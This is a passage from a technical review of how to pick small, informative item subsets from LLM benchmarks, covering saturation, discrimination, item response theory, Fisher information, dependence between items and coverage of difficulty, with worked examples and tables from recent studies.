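| Signal-to-noise ratio | Gap between the best and worst model | Changes late in training | Scores from several checkpoints |

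An evaluator who compares finished commercial models has no checkpoints to test, so separability is the most practical of the three measures. Paired comparisons are preferable to separate confidence intervals for calculating it.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly everything in it. The remaining differences between them then rest on a few items.

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 original problems, each spending weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. The best model scored about 5% at the July 2025 launch, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. On the revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and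 Claude Fable 5 90.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, of which Epoch AI keeps 41 private. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of those 41, and Fable 5's to 37, so the gap of 7 points is only three problems. If the models were equally good and their results differed on only three problems, one of them would still solve all three that the other missed a quarter of the time. A future model with a perfect score would beat Astra by only one problem.

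Epoch declared the tier saturated for a slightly different reason. Astra had solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, so every problem now had a correct answer from at least one model. Tier 4 can still separate weaker models, since saturation depends on which models the evaluator wants to compare.

Whether a benchmark is saturated also depends on the set-up used to test the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, and describes that benchmark as saturated too. ARC Prize, the organization behind the games, measured 62.7% with its standard software around the model (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*), which still leaves plenty of room to tell models apart.

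Replacing a saturated benchmark with a much harder one can create the opposite problem, where models fail almost every item. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 problems that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. According to henry, Astra solved two of them in September. A model that solves none would score only about 3 percentage points lower, and the other 66 problems would not separate the two models.

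### Choosing items by how well they discriminate

*MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses discrimination to choose a subset of multiple-choice items. The method takes into account which answer each model chose, as well as whether it was right.

The method assumes that a model either knows an item or doesn't. Each answer option has a plausibility, and knowing the item adds an amount d to the plausibility of the correct option. If four options are otherwise equally plausible, the chance of choosing the correct one is

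e^d / (e^d + 3)

for a model that knows the item, and 25% for one that does not. With d = 2.2 the first chance is 75%, so the item discriminates well. With d = 0 it is also 25%, and with d = -1 it falls to 11%, which means that knowing the item makes a model less likely to choose the answer in the key. The probability that a model knows an item depends on how well its abilities match the skills the item needs.

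MetaEval describes each item by its d, the plausibility of its options and the skills it requires, then groups similar items and keeps one from each group. Keeping only the items with the highest d could leave an evaluator with many near-copies of the same item. The score on the subset is either a plain average or a mixture of that average and the model's predicted performance on the other items.

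Wang and colleagues took 213 models from a public leaderboard, fitted the method to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. With the largest subsets on five benchmarks (125 or 300 items), the mean estimation error was 2.7 points for the plain average and 2.3 for the mixture. The error was lowest on MMLU-Pro, at 1.2 points with 300 of about 12,000 items.

The paper doesn't compare MetaEval with random sampling, but we can estimate the comparison from the standard error formula. For a model that scores between 30% and 70% on MMLU-Pro, 300 random items give an average error of a little over 2 points. Matching MetaEval's error of 1.2 points would take roughly 900 to 1,000 random items, so MetaEval saves about two thirds of the runs. It saves much less on GPQA, where the plain average over 125 chosen items was off by 2.7 points, compared with about 3 for random items. Grouping items by which models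 passed them lowered the error to 2.1 points. The test models came from the same leaderboard as the source models, so these results apply only to interpolation.

The study also provides evidence that d measures a real property of items. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into five equal groups by d. The group with the highest d ranked the models much as the full benchmark did, with an average Spearman's rho of 0.90. On some benchmarks, the group with the lowest d ranked them partly in reverse. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MuSR (a test of multistep reasoning) had many items with a negative d.

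Choosing items that separate models well adds little to ranking accuracy, because random subsets already rank models well. Qian and colleagues kept the 35% of items that best separated their models with few reversals of the expected order. The ranking from these items had a Kendall's tau of 0.93 with the full ranking, compared with 0.91 for random selection, which varied by 0.04 between draws. The chosen items also distorted the scores, as DatBench's did. The strongest model's score rose from 69% to 92%, and the weakest model's fell from 29% to 15%.

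### Discriminating items can measure the wrong thing

All these measures show that models differ on an item, but not why. For example, Pall's study scored the same answers in two ways. The strict method compared the text of each answer with a reference, while in the other a small language model judged whether the answer was correct. The two rankings of the twelve models had a Spearman's rho of -0.27, which with so few models is compatible with no relationship.

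The numerical questions separated the models most under strict scoring, with scores from 85% to 49%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest on them, although the judge ranked it first overall. Much of the separation on these questions may therefore reflect how models write their answers. The judge also makes mistakes, so its ranking isn't the true one either. But an evaluator who used the strict results to pick the most discriminating items would have picked many of these numerical questions.

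Item-total correlation is little help here. If strict scoring fails the same models on many items because of answer format, those failures also lower the models' totals, so the items still correlate well with the total.

A correct answer can also come from the wrong method. According to henry, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, said that earlier AI models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. An automatic grader that checks only the final answer gives a correct answer the same point whichever method produced it.

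Removing items with low correlations can also narrow what a benchmark measures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software index. In a benchmark made mostly of mathematics, a good programming item that Fable passes and Astra fails would look faulty. Calculating the correlation separately within each subject avoids this problem if each subject has enough items for a reliable total.

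## Choosing items with item response theory

Pair counts and item-total correlations describe how an item worked on one group of source models. Item response theory (IRT) also predicts how the item would work on a model of any ability. An evaluator who mainly wants to compare strong models can then look for items that are informative about them.

### The two-parameter model

Most of the studies below use the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the chance p that a model with ability θ passes an item:

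p = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability around b. If b = 0 and a = 2, models with abilities of -1, 0 and 1 have a 12%, 50% and 88% chance of passing. If a = 0.5 instead, their chances are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is stronger.

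The software looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed response matrix likely. The ability scale has no natural units, so by convention the source models' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with an ability of 2 is therefore far ahead of most others.

*What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. In the 2PL, a model's estimated ability depends on the sum of the discriminations (a) of the items it passes. Suppose a test has two items with a = 2 and two with a = 0.5. Model G passes only the first two, and model H passes only the other two. Both score 50%, but G's sum is 4 and H's is 1, so G gets the higher ability estimate. A ranking by ability can therefore differ from a ranking by score, even on the full benchmark.

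### Fisher information

An answer says a lot about ability if the chance of passing changes quickly with ability and the answer isn't too random. Fisher information combines the two by dividing the square of the slope by the variance of the answer. In the 2PL, the slope of p at ability θ is a × p(1 - p) and the variance is p(1 - p), so

information = a²p(1 - p)

For a given discrimination, an item gives the most information about a model that has a 50% chance of passing it. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information at that point. The information from several items can be summed if the answers are independent once ability is known, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

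Suppose an evaluator picks 25 items with a = 2 and b = 0. For a model with ability 0, the information per item is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.20. A model with ability 2 passes each item 98.2% of the time, so the information per item is only 4 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.07. The total is about 1.8 and the standard error is 0.75, nearly four times as large.

The table compares this set with one that has five items at each of the difficulties -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, all with a = 2.

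| Model's ability | Standard error, 25 items at difficulty 0 | Standard error, difficulties spread from -2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.63 |

Spreading out the difficulties makes the estimate worse for average models and much better for strong ones. With all 25 items at difficulty 0, a model with an ability of 2 passes every item about 64% of the time and a model with an ability of 3 does so 94% of the time, so both will usually get perfect scores. A perfect score has no finite best-fitting ability, so the software has to rely on a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible.

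High discrimination has a similar drawback, because it concentrates an item's information in a narrow range of abilities. An item with a = 2 and b = 0 has four times the information of an item with a = 1 and b = 0 at ability 0, but less at ability 2 (0.07 compared with 0.10). *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares tests by their average information per item over a chosen band of abilities, since the information at one ability is a poor guide to the rest of the range.

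### Three rules for choosing a fixed set

The evaluator has to turn these curves into one list of items for models of many abilities. Researchers have used three main rules:

- **Highest total information.** Add up each item's information over all the source models and keep the items with the largest sums.
- **Greedy marginal gain.** Build the subset one item at a time. At each step, add the item that most reduces the sum of the source models' standard errors, given the items already in the subset.
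- **Best item in each ability band.** Divide the range of abilities into bands and keep the most informative item for each band.

The total-information rule does not account for the items already in the subset. For example, there might be three source models with an ability of 0, one with an ability of 2, and a large supply of items with a = 2, half at difficulty 0 and half at difficulty 2. An item at difficulty 0 has a total information of 3 × 1 + 0.07 = 3.07, and an item at difficulty 2 has 3 × 0.07 + 1 = 1.21. The rule therefore chooses every item at difficulty 0 before any at difficulty 2.

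The greedy rule also starts with an item at difficulty 0. A second such item would reduce the sum of the four standard errors to 4.8, while an item at difficulty 2 would reduce it to 3.9, so the rule picks the harder item second. The band rule would choose the same pair if it had one band around each ability.

Kipnis and colleagues (2025) used the band rule as the last stage in building metabench, which keeps less than 3% of the 28,632 items in six benchmarks. They set the bands by quantiles of the estimated abilities, so bands are narrow where many models have similar abilities. They tuned the settings with an automatic search.

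*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) reimplemented metabench without the step that filters items by information. Fitting the IRT model and predicting scores from it typically gave a root mean squared error of about 1 on test models. Filtering often reduced the set to fewer than 200 items, but it consistently raised the error. A smaller set would usually have a larger error however the items were chosen, so this result doesn't show whether filtering chose better items than a random draw of the same size would have.

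### Tests on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared selecting items by information with selecting them at random in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. They used six safety benchmarks, where a model usually passes an item by responding safely. The response matrices had 29 to 82 models and 100 to 11,435 items.

For each benchmark, they repeatedly set aside ten models at random. They fitted the 2PL and chose the items using only the remaining models, then checked how well the subset ranked the ten. The table shows Spearman's rho between the subset and full-benchmark rankings, averaged over 70 to 100 such splits. "Greedy by difficulty" is the greedy rule constrained to choose in turn from four groups of items, from easiest to hardest. The information rules rank models by estimated ability, and the random column uses the plain average.

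| Benchmark (all items) | Items run | Total information | Greedy | Greedy by difficulty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 38 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 51 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety (100) | 20 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench (400) | 17 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
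| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (11,435) | 68 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| SafetyBench (11,435) | over 3,000 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The greedy rule was clearly better than random selection with small subsets of the first three benchmarks, but about the same on HarmBench and WMDP. On SafetyBench, the plain greedy rule did worse than random selection at both sizes in the table, even with more than a quarter of the benchmark. Random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, fewer than any other method needed.

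The total-information rule was usually the weakest of the three and fell well below random selection on Anthropic Red Team and HarmBench. One would expect this if the rule keeps adding items that measure the same part of the ability range. Forcing a spread of difficulties helped a lot on SafetyBench.

SafetyBench and WMDP had only 29 models each. Spagliardi and colleagues set ten aside, which left 19 for estimating two parameters per item. Errors in those estimates may explain why the information rules did poorly on these two benchmarks. HarmBench had 77 models, though, and Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that it is easy to compress.

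The subset sizes in the table also somewhat favor the information rules, because the study chose most of them based on where a related adaptive method, which selects each model's items during testing, did well. Rho can also be high even when a subset ranks many models incorrectly. If a subset swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on through all ten models, rho would still be 0.94.

On AIR-Bench 2024, the greedy rule reached 0.90 with about 11 items, 99.8% fewer than the full benchmark. But 38 random items reached 0.93, so choosing by information saves fewer than 30 prompts per new model. To achieve that saving, the study used about 410,000 recorded responses from 72 source models. This is worthwhile if those records already exist or if each item is very expensive to run. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend IRT mainly for benchmarks that will be run on many models, and advise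 running the full benchmark for one-off evaluations or small benchmarks.

They also tried to predict when IRT would help. They expected careful item selection to help most when a few items discriminate far better than the rest. They measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean. It only partly predicted the benefit. AIR-Bench 2024 had a high value (0.92), and IRT clearly helped there with very few items. But IRT also helped on SimpleSafety, which had the lowest value (0.46), and didn't help on HarmBench, which had a middling value (0.61).

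The paper also reports that estimated abilities separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9%, giving 43 and 1 unsafe responses out of 1,000, were almost five units apart. That difference is real, but an item gives very little information about a model that passes almost every item, so estimates at the top of the range are imprecise and depend heavily on the prior.

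In a larger safety study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found moderate benefits from fixed sets. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, found that the benchmarks measured roughly three abilities, and built a 25-item test for each ability. They chose the items using 75% of the models and tested them on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. They compared each test with random sets that had the same number of items from each benchmark, and used the same method to convert answers into estimates.

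| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Random items needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing requests | 0.047 | 0.062 | about 44 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | about 34 |
| Handling harm that depends on context | 0.065 | 0.067 | about 27 |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes random sampling error falls with the square root of the number of items. By this estimate, 25 chosen items were equivalent to 27 to 44 random ones. For a combined score over all eight benchmarks, a fixed set chosen by information was better than random selection with 10 to 50 items and worse with more than 50.

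One likely reason for the crossover is that the fixed set uses up the best items first, as Spagliardi and colleagues suggest for AIR-Bench 2024. A larger random set will include some of those items by chance and also keeps the benchmark's mix of easy and hard items.

### When items share more than ability

The standard errors above assume that a model's answers are independent once its ability is known. Related items, such as DROP questions about the same passage, break this assumption. For example, a model that knows more about birds than its general ability suggests will do better than predicted on every bird question, so each extra bird question adds little information about that ability.

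To measure the loss, take each answer minus the chance of passing that the 2PL predicts. These leftovers are called residuals. If n items are equally informative and the average correlation between two items' residuals is r, then adding up the standardized residuals gives a variance of

n + n(n - 1)r = n × (1 + (n - 1)r)

instead of the n that independent items would give. The variance of the ability estimate grows by the same factor, so n items are worth only

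effective items = n / (1 + (n - 1)r)

The effective number of items can never exceed 1/r, however many items the evaluator adds. An informal estimate of r for Omni-MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, was roughly 0.0008, based on about 1,000 items and 70 models. With that value, 1,000 items count as about 556. The last column of the table uses a much larger, invented correlation.

| Items | Effective items, r = 0.0008 | Effective items, r = 0.05 |
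|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.5 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 93 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 556 | 20 |

If the Omni-MATH estimate is right, dependence matters a lot for the whole benchmark but very little for a typical small subset. But the estimate is uncertain. Two other calculations from the same data, which corrected for bias differently, gave 0.0019 and 0.0013, which would make 1,000 items equivalent to about 345 or 435 independent ones. With only 200 of the items, the estimate was 0.0015 plus or minus 0.0010, so a small pilot would not have measured r precisely enough to be useful. More source models would improve the estimate.

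The formula also rests on assumptions that the estimate's author admits are doubtful or plainly false. It treats every item as equally informative, and it assumes that the correlation between two items' residuals is unrelated to how informative the items are. It also uses correlations across models to estimate the error for a single model.

The average can also hide groups of closely related items. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analyzed 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their method places models and items on a map, where a model does better on nearby items than its overall level predicts. The 250 items of one task, about following directions, formed two clusters, one with the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and one with the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes."

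In another task, two versions of the same Mistral model differed by four correct answers out of 250. One scored about 30 percentage points higher than the other when the correct option was A, but about 35 points lower when it was C. Across the whole collection, two other models differed by 14 correct answers. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of these answer preferences from the models' scores, the two models moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

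A small subset could contain a much larger share of "No" items than the full benchmark. Choosing items by information may make this more likely, because items that depend on the same hidden habit predict one another and can appear to discriminate well. An evaluator can check for this by calculating residual correlations among the chosen items, and can reduce it by limiting how many share a passage, topic or answer. Researchers can also estimate several abilities for each model, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) does using methods from optimal experimental design.

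### How far to trust the item parameters

Calculating Fisher information requires a and b, but the evaluator only has estimates of them, which can be badly wrong. In the previous section's example, the three strongest of six models passed item X and the three weakest failed it. A steeper curve always fits such a pattern better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. With few source models, many ordinary items will produce a pattern like this by luck, and selecting for the highest information will pick them.

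Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their models into two random halves. They found the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, then re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. The items kept 28% of their original discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors that pull extreme values toward typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

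The loss of information is larger because information depends on the square of discrimination. An item that keeps 28% of its discrimination has only about 8% of the expected information near its difficulty. Even with the priors, the chosen items would have roughly half the information first estimated. The evaluator should therefore calculate a subset's precision with models that were not used to choose it.

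A traditional rule in educational testing is that fitting a 2PL reliably takes at least 200 test takers, according to *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026). That paper fitted a 2PL to results from 15 models. The fit did not converge, even with a penalty on extreme discriminations, and it produced abilities ranging from -15.9 to 11.1. A simpler fit, with the same discrimination for every item, converged and ranked the models in the same order as their scores. Few benchmark studies have 200 models. Spagliardi and colleagues used between 19 and 72 to choose items, depending on the benchmark.

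In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested IRT software on simulated data, where the true abilities and item parameters are known. They based the simulations on six widely used benchmarks and ran 18,000 conditions, covering three IRT models and four estimation methods. Some classical methods were too slow for large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few AI models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both situations are common in practice, since evaluators often have a cluster of similar strong models and a few much weaker ones.

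The choice of IRT model also changes which items look best. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares three IRT models on translated benchmarks, using about 100 AI models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The one-parameter model (1PL) gives every item the same discrimination. The 2PL estimates each item's discrimination, and the 3PL adds a minimum chance of passing by guessing. For each IRT model, Dhar et al. kept the half of the items with the most information at ability 0. Two random halves would share about 50% of their items.

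| Versions compared | Items in common, MGSM (school mathematics) | Items in common, Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1PL and 2PL | 57% | 69% |
| 1PL and 3PL | 58% | 62% |
| 2PL and 3PL | 96% | 74% |

(These percentages are converted from the median Jaccard similarities in the paper.)

The 1PL and 2PL item choices agreed only a little more than chance on MGSM. The 1PL gives all items the same discrimination, so it ranks items highest when a model of average ability has a 50% chance of passing them, much like the pair counts in the previous section. The 2PL ranking mostly follows the estimated discrimination.

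The 1PL, the simplest version, preserved model rankings best. On held-out models, the median Spearman's rho with the full MGSM ranking was 0.972 for the 1PL, 0.953 for the 2PL and 0.951 for the 3PL. On Global MMLU, the medians were 1.000, 0.831 and 0.691, respectively. A median of 1.000 from about 33 items is surprisingly high, so the smaller differences on MGSM are probably a better guide.

Dhar and colleagues also found that discrimination changed most when the items were translated. On MGSM, agreement between the 11 languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for the order of the items by difficulty and only 0.19 for discrimination. The most informative items in English may therefore not be the most informative in Swahili.

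Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether items have equal discrimination and rejected that assumption on all eight of their safety benchmarks. The 2PL can still choose worse items, even when it describes the whole benchmark better, because selection favors the items whose discrimination the model has overestimated the most.

### One method, two opposite results

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, report one of the most impressive results for selection by information. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate four parameters for each item. Besides difficulty and discrimination, these are a guessing rate c and a maximum chance of passing d, which can be below 100% if a question is ambiguous:

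p = c + (d - c) / (1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

They fitted it to 12 models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, then compared rankings from different subsets with a ranking based on human preferences. The table shows Kendall's tau for the strong models only.

| Items | Kendall's tau with human preferences |
|---|---|
| All items | 0.24 |
| 1,000 random items | 0.24 |
| 400 items with the most information | 0.71 |
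| 1,000 items with the most information | 0.90 |

These values of tau come from seven models, which form 21 pairs. Scores on the full set ranked 13 of the pairs the same way as human preferences, and scores on the 1,000 chosen items ranked 20 the same way. When weaker models were included, choosing items raised tau only from 0.64 to 0.69. The data used to fit the item parameters included responses from the models being compared, so the result doesn't show that the chosen items would work on new models.

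Choosing items by discrimination alone did not work in this study. The 1,000 items with the highest discrimination mainly separated the strong models from the weak ones, so all the strong models got practically the same score. As in the earlier example, steep items are very informative near their difficulty and almost useless elsewhere.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, applied the same kind of network to 29,309 of these items, but measured how well a subset reproduces the models' ranking on the full set. The study tested the ordinary information formula and a version that averages information over the uncertainty in each item's difficulty. The table shows Kendall's tau when models are ranked by their plain average on the subset. The random column averages the paper's two sets of random draws.

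| Items | Ordinary information | Averaged information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Neither criterion reliably beat random selection. When the study ranked models by their estimated abilities instead of plain averages, random selection beat both criteria at every subset size. Mandujano Reyes argues that this test is unusually easy because the full ranking comes from the same fitted network that scores the subsets. That would explain why random items did so well, but not why the supposedly more informative items often did worse.

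The two papers disagree mostly because they set different goals. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the full set orders eight of the 21 model pairs against human preferences, while the 1,000 chosen items do so for only one. The two rankings must therefore differ on at least seven pairs, so the tau between them is at most 0.33. A subset that matched human preferences this well could not closely reproduce the full set's ranking, and an evaluator who only wants a cheaper version of the same benchmark would count that as a failure.

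Mandujano Reyes also found that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had clearly different abilities. That is hard to believe, since Zhou and colleagues deliberately included weak models such as Vicuna-7B and strong ones such as DeepSeek-V3. Thousands of items should easily separate those two, so the method probably overstates the uncertainty in ability.

With the ordinary information formula, 21% of the items provided practically no information about a model a quarter of the way up the ranking, and 88% provided practically none about the strongest model. Averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty reduced the share for the strongest model to 6.5%. Part of this drop occurs because averaging allows for the possibility that an item which looks too easy may be harder than estimated, so the drop does not mean that the benchmark measures strong models well. But averaging stops the selection from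 depending on a few overconfident estimates, and with 400 items it raised tau from 0.55 to 0.86, about the same as random selection achieved.

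## Choosing items that cover the range of abilities

Items chosen for discrimination or information can all come from one topic or one level of difficulty. That may be fine for ranking a few similar models, but an evaluator who wants to know where a model fails needs coverage, meaning items that represent the whole range of interest.

The range to cover can be content, difficulty, or model behavior. A set of items covers content if it includes every topic or skill in the benchmark, and difficulty if it includes items at every level from the easiest to the hardest. It covers model behavior if every item left out has a column in the response matrix much like that of some item kept.

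A subset can have one kind of coverage and lack the others. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) mapped questions from six MMLU subjects by how 14 language models answered them. High school and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other pair of subjects, but their questions were often not neighbors on the map. The nearest neighbor of a college chemistry question was as likely to be a clinical knowledge question as another college chemistry question. An evaluator who picked one item from each region of this map could miss a subject completely.

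### Dense test sets

We can measure coverage by treating each item as a point in a space where similar items are close together. The covering radius of the chosen items is the greatest distance from any point in the space to the nearest chosen item. On a scale from 0 to 1, items at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have a covering radius of 0.1. If we remove the item at 0.5, that point is 0.2 away from the nearest remaining items, so the radius doubles.

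A test set is dense if its covering radius is below a chosen limit. The word also has other meanings. In mathematics, a dense set comes arbitrarily close to every point, which no finite set of items can do in a continuous space. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) calls a response matrix dense when it has few empty cells. Others call a region dense when it contains many similar items, which makes it a good place to remove items.

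A small covering radius is useful if performance changes smoothly across the space. Suppose a model's chance of passing never changes by more than 10 percentage points over a distance of 0.1. If the covering radius is 0.1, the chance at every untested point is within 10 points of the chance on some tested item. Without smoothness there is no such guarantee, and a model can fail between two items that it passes. (Proofs about families of tasks can sometimes replace this assumption.)

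The number of items needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and the distance between two points is their largest difference on any one dimension (the maximum norm). If each item covers every point within 0.1 of it, it covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each edge of the space, so covering n dimensions takes 5ⁿ items.

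| Dimensions | Items for a radius of 0.1 | Items for a radius of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 1,000,000 |

A typical small subset cannot come close to this in six dimensions. No matter how an evaluator places 100 items, some point will be at least 0.23 away from all of them.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had 16,108 items to cover a space of 19 dimensions with six levels each. They calculated that one item for every combination of levels would take 6¹⁹ items, or about 609 trillion.

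Real items and models fill much less of the space than these numbers imply. Vivek and colleagues collected answers from 87 combinations of models and prompts on six language tasks. They could reproduce the models' confidence in the correct answer using two to seven underlying patterns per task, with an average error of 0.1 or less. A set may therefore need only a few items to cover model behavior, even when it would need many to cover content.

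### Gaps along the difficulty scale

Difficulty is the easiest space to cover because it has only one dimension. A gap in the difficulties of the chosen items makes it hard to separate models whose abilities fall within it. For example, suppose three items have a discrimination of 2 and difficulties of -2, -1 and 2, and two models have abilities of 0 and 1, in the gap between -1 and 2. The stronger model's chance of passing is 2 percentage points higher on the first item and 10 points higher on each of the other two. On a new item with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 0.5, it would be 46 points higher, about twice the combined difference on the three existing items.

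Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured such gaps in 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They estimated item difficulties with IRT, using 12 models for most of the benchmarks, then rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to between 0 and 1. They define the maximum gap as the longest stretch of this scale without an item. If that gap lies between two items, its midpoint is half its length from each item, so the covering radius is half the maximum gap.

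The maximum gap was at least 0.10 in eight of the benchmarks. Six of those eight have 50 items or fewer, so chance may explain many of the gaps. The last column of the table shows the average maximum gap for the same number of items placed at random along the scale. The standard formula for this average, with n items, is (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n + 1))/(n + 1).

| Benchmark | Items | Maximum gap | Expected from random placement |
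|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.179 | 0.130 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.119 | 0.130 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0.217 | 0.105 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| BBH, ordering five objects | 250 | 0.128 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.058 | 0.014 |

The gaps between item difficulties in the AIME competitions are about as large as expected for 30 items. The gaps in HumanEval and the BBH task are about five times larger than expected, so their item difficulties are bunched together.

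Sun and colleagues also proved a limit on what a benchmark can detect when training improves a model only on items within some interval of difficulty. If the interval is wider than the maximum gap, it must contain an item, and repeating that item enough times will show the improvement. Otherwise, the interval may contain no items, in which case the benchmark cannot detect the improvement however many times the evaluator repeats each item.

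This worst case doesn't fit well with the IRT model that Sun and colleagues used to estimate the difficulties. In that model, a gain in ability raises the chance of passing every item, including those at the edges of a gap. Suppose HumanEval's difficulties span 8 units of the ability scale, which would make its largest gap 1.3 units wide. With a discrimination of 1, each item at the edge would still provide 90% as much information about a model in the middle of the gap as an item whose difficulty exactly matched the model's ability. So gaps of this size matter mainly if performance drops sharply with difficulty, or if training can improve performance on items in a narrow band of difficulty without changing it on the rest.

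A benchmark can also have small gaps and still be lopsided. Sun and colleagues measured this as the average distance items would have to move along the scale to be evenly spread. MATH-500 has a small maximum gap, but its items would have to move by 0.164 on average, one of the largest values in the study. For CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 agent tasks, the average move is only 0.036, although the maximum gap is 0.113. An even spread is a neutral default, but an evaluator who knows how hard the real work will be should choose items that match that difficulty instead.

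Sun and colleagues' BenchFill method adds items to fill the gaps. A language model rewrites existing items, and the source models attempt each new version to measure its difficulty. The search continues from the versions whose difficulty is closest to the middle of the gap. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the total width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Perfectly placed items would have reduced it by 35%, and a simpler rewriting method with the same budget achieved 18%. These reductions are not evidence that the longer benchmarks detect training progress better.

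Rescaling each benchmark separately also hides a lack of items hard enough for a new frontier model, which is the most important gap for many evaluators. A benchmark can have closely spaced items from its easiest to its hardest and still have this gap.

### Placing items by how source models answered

To cover model behavior, the evaluator has to define how far apart two items are. Anchor Points does this with the source models' confidence, which is the probability each model gives to the correct answer. It works as follows:

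1. For each pair of items, calculate the correlation between the source models' confidence on one and on the other, after a transformation that stretches out values near 0 and 1. The distance is 1 minus this correlation.
2. Choose the items that minimize the total distance from every item in the benchmark to its nearest chosen item. These are the anchor points.
3. Assign each remaining item to its nearest anchor point, which forms clusters.
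4. Run the target model on the anchor points and average its confidence in the correct answers, weighting each one by the size of its cluster.

Suppose ten items form clusters of six, three and one, and a target model's confidence on the three anchor points is 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighting each anchor point by its cluster's share of the items gives a score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.68, while the plain average is 0.50. The weights keep the mix of items close to that of the full benchmark.

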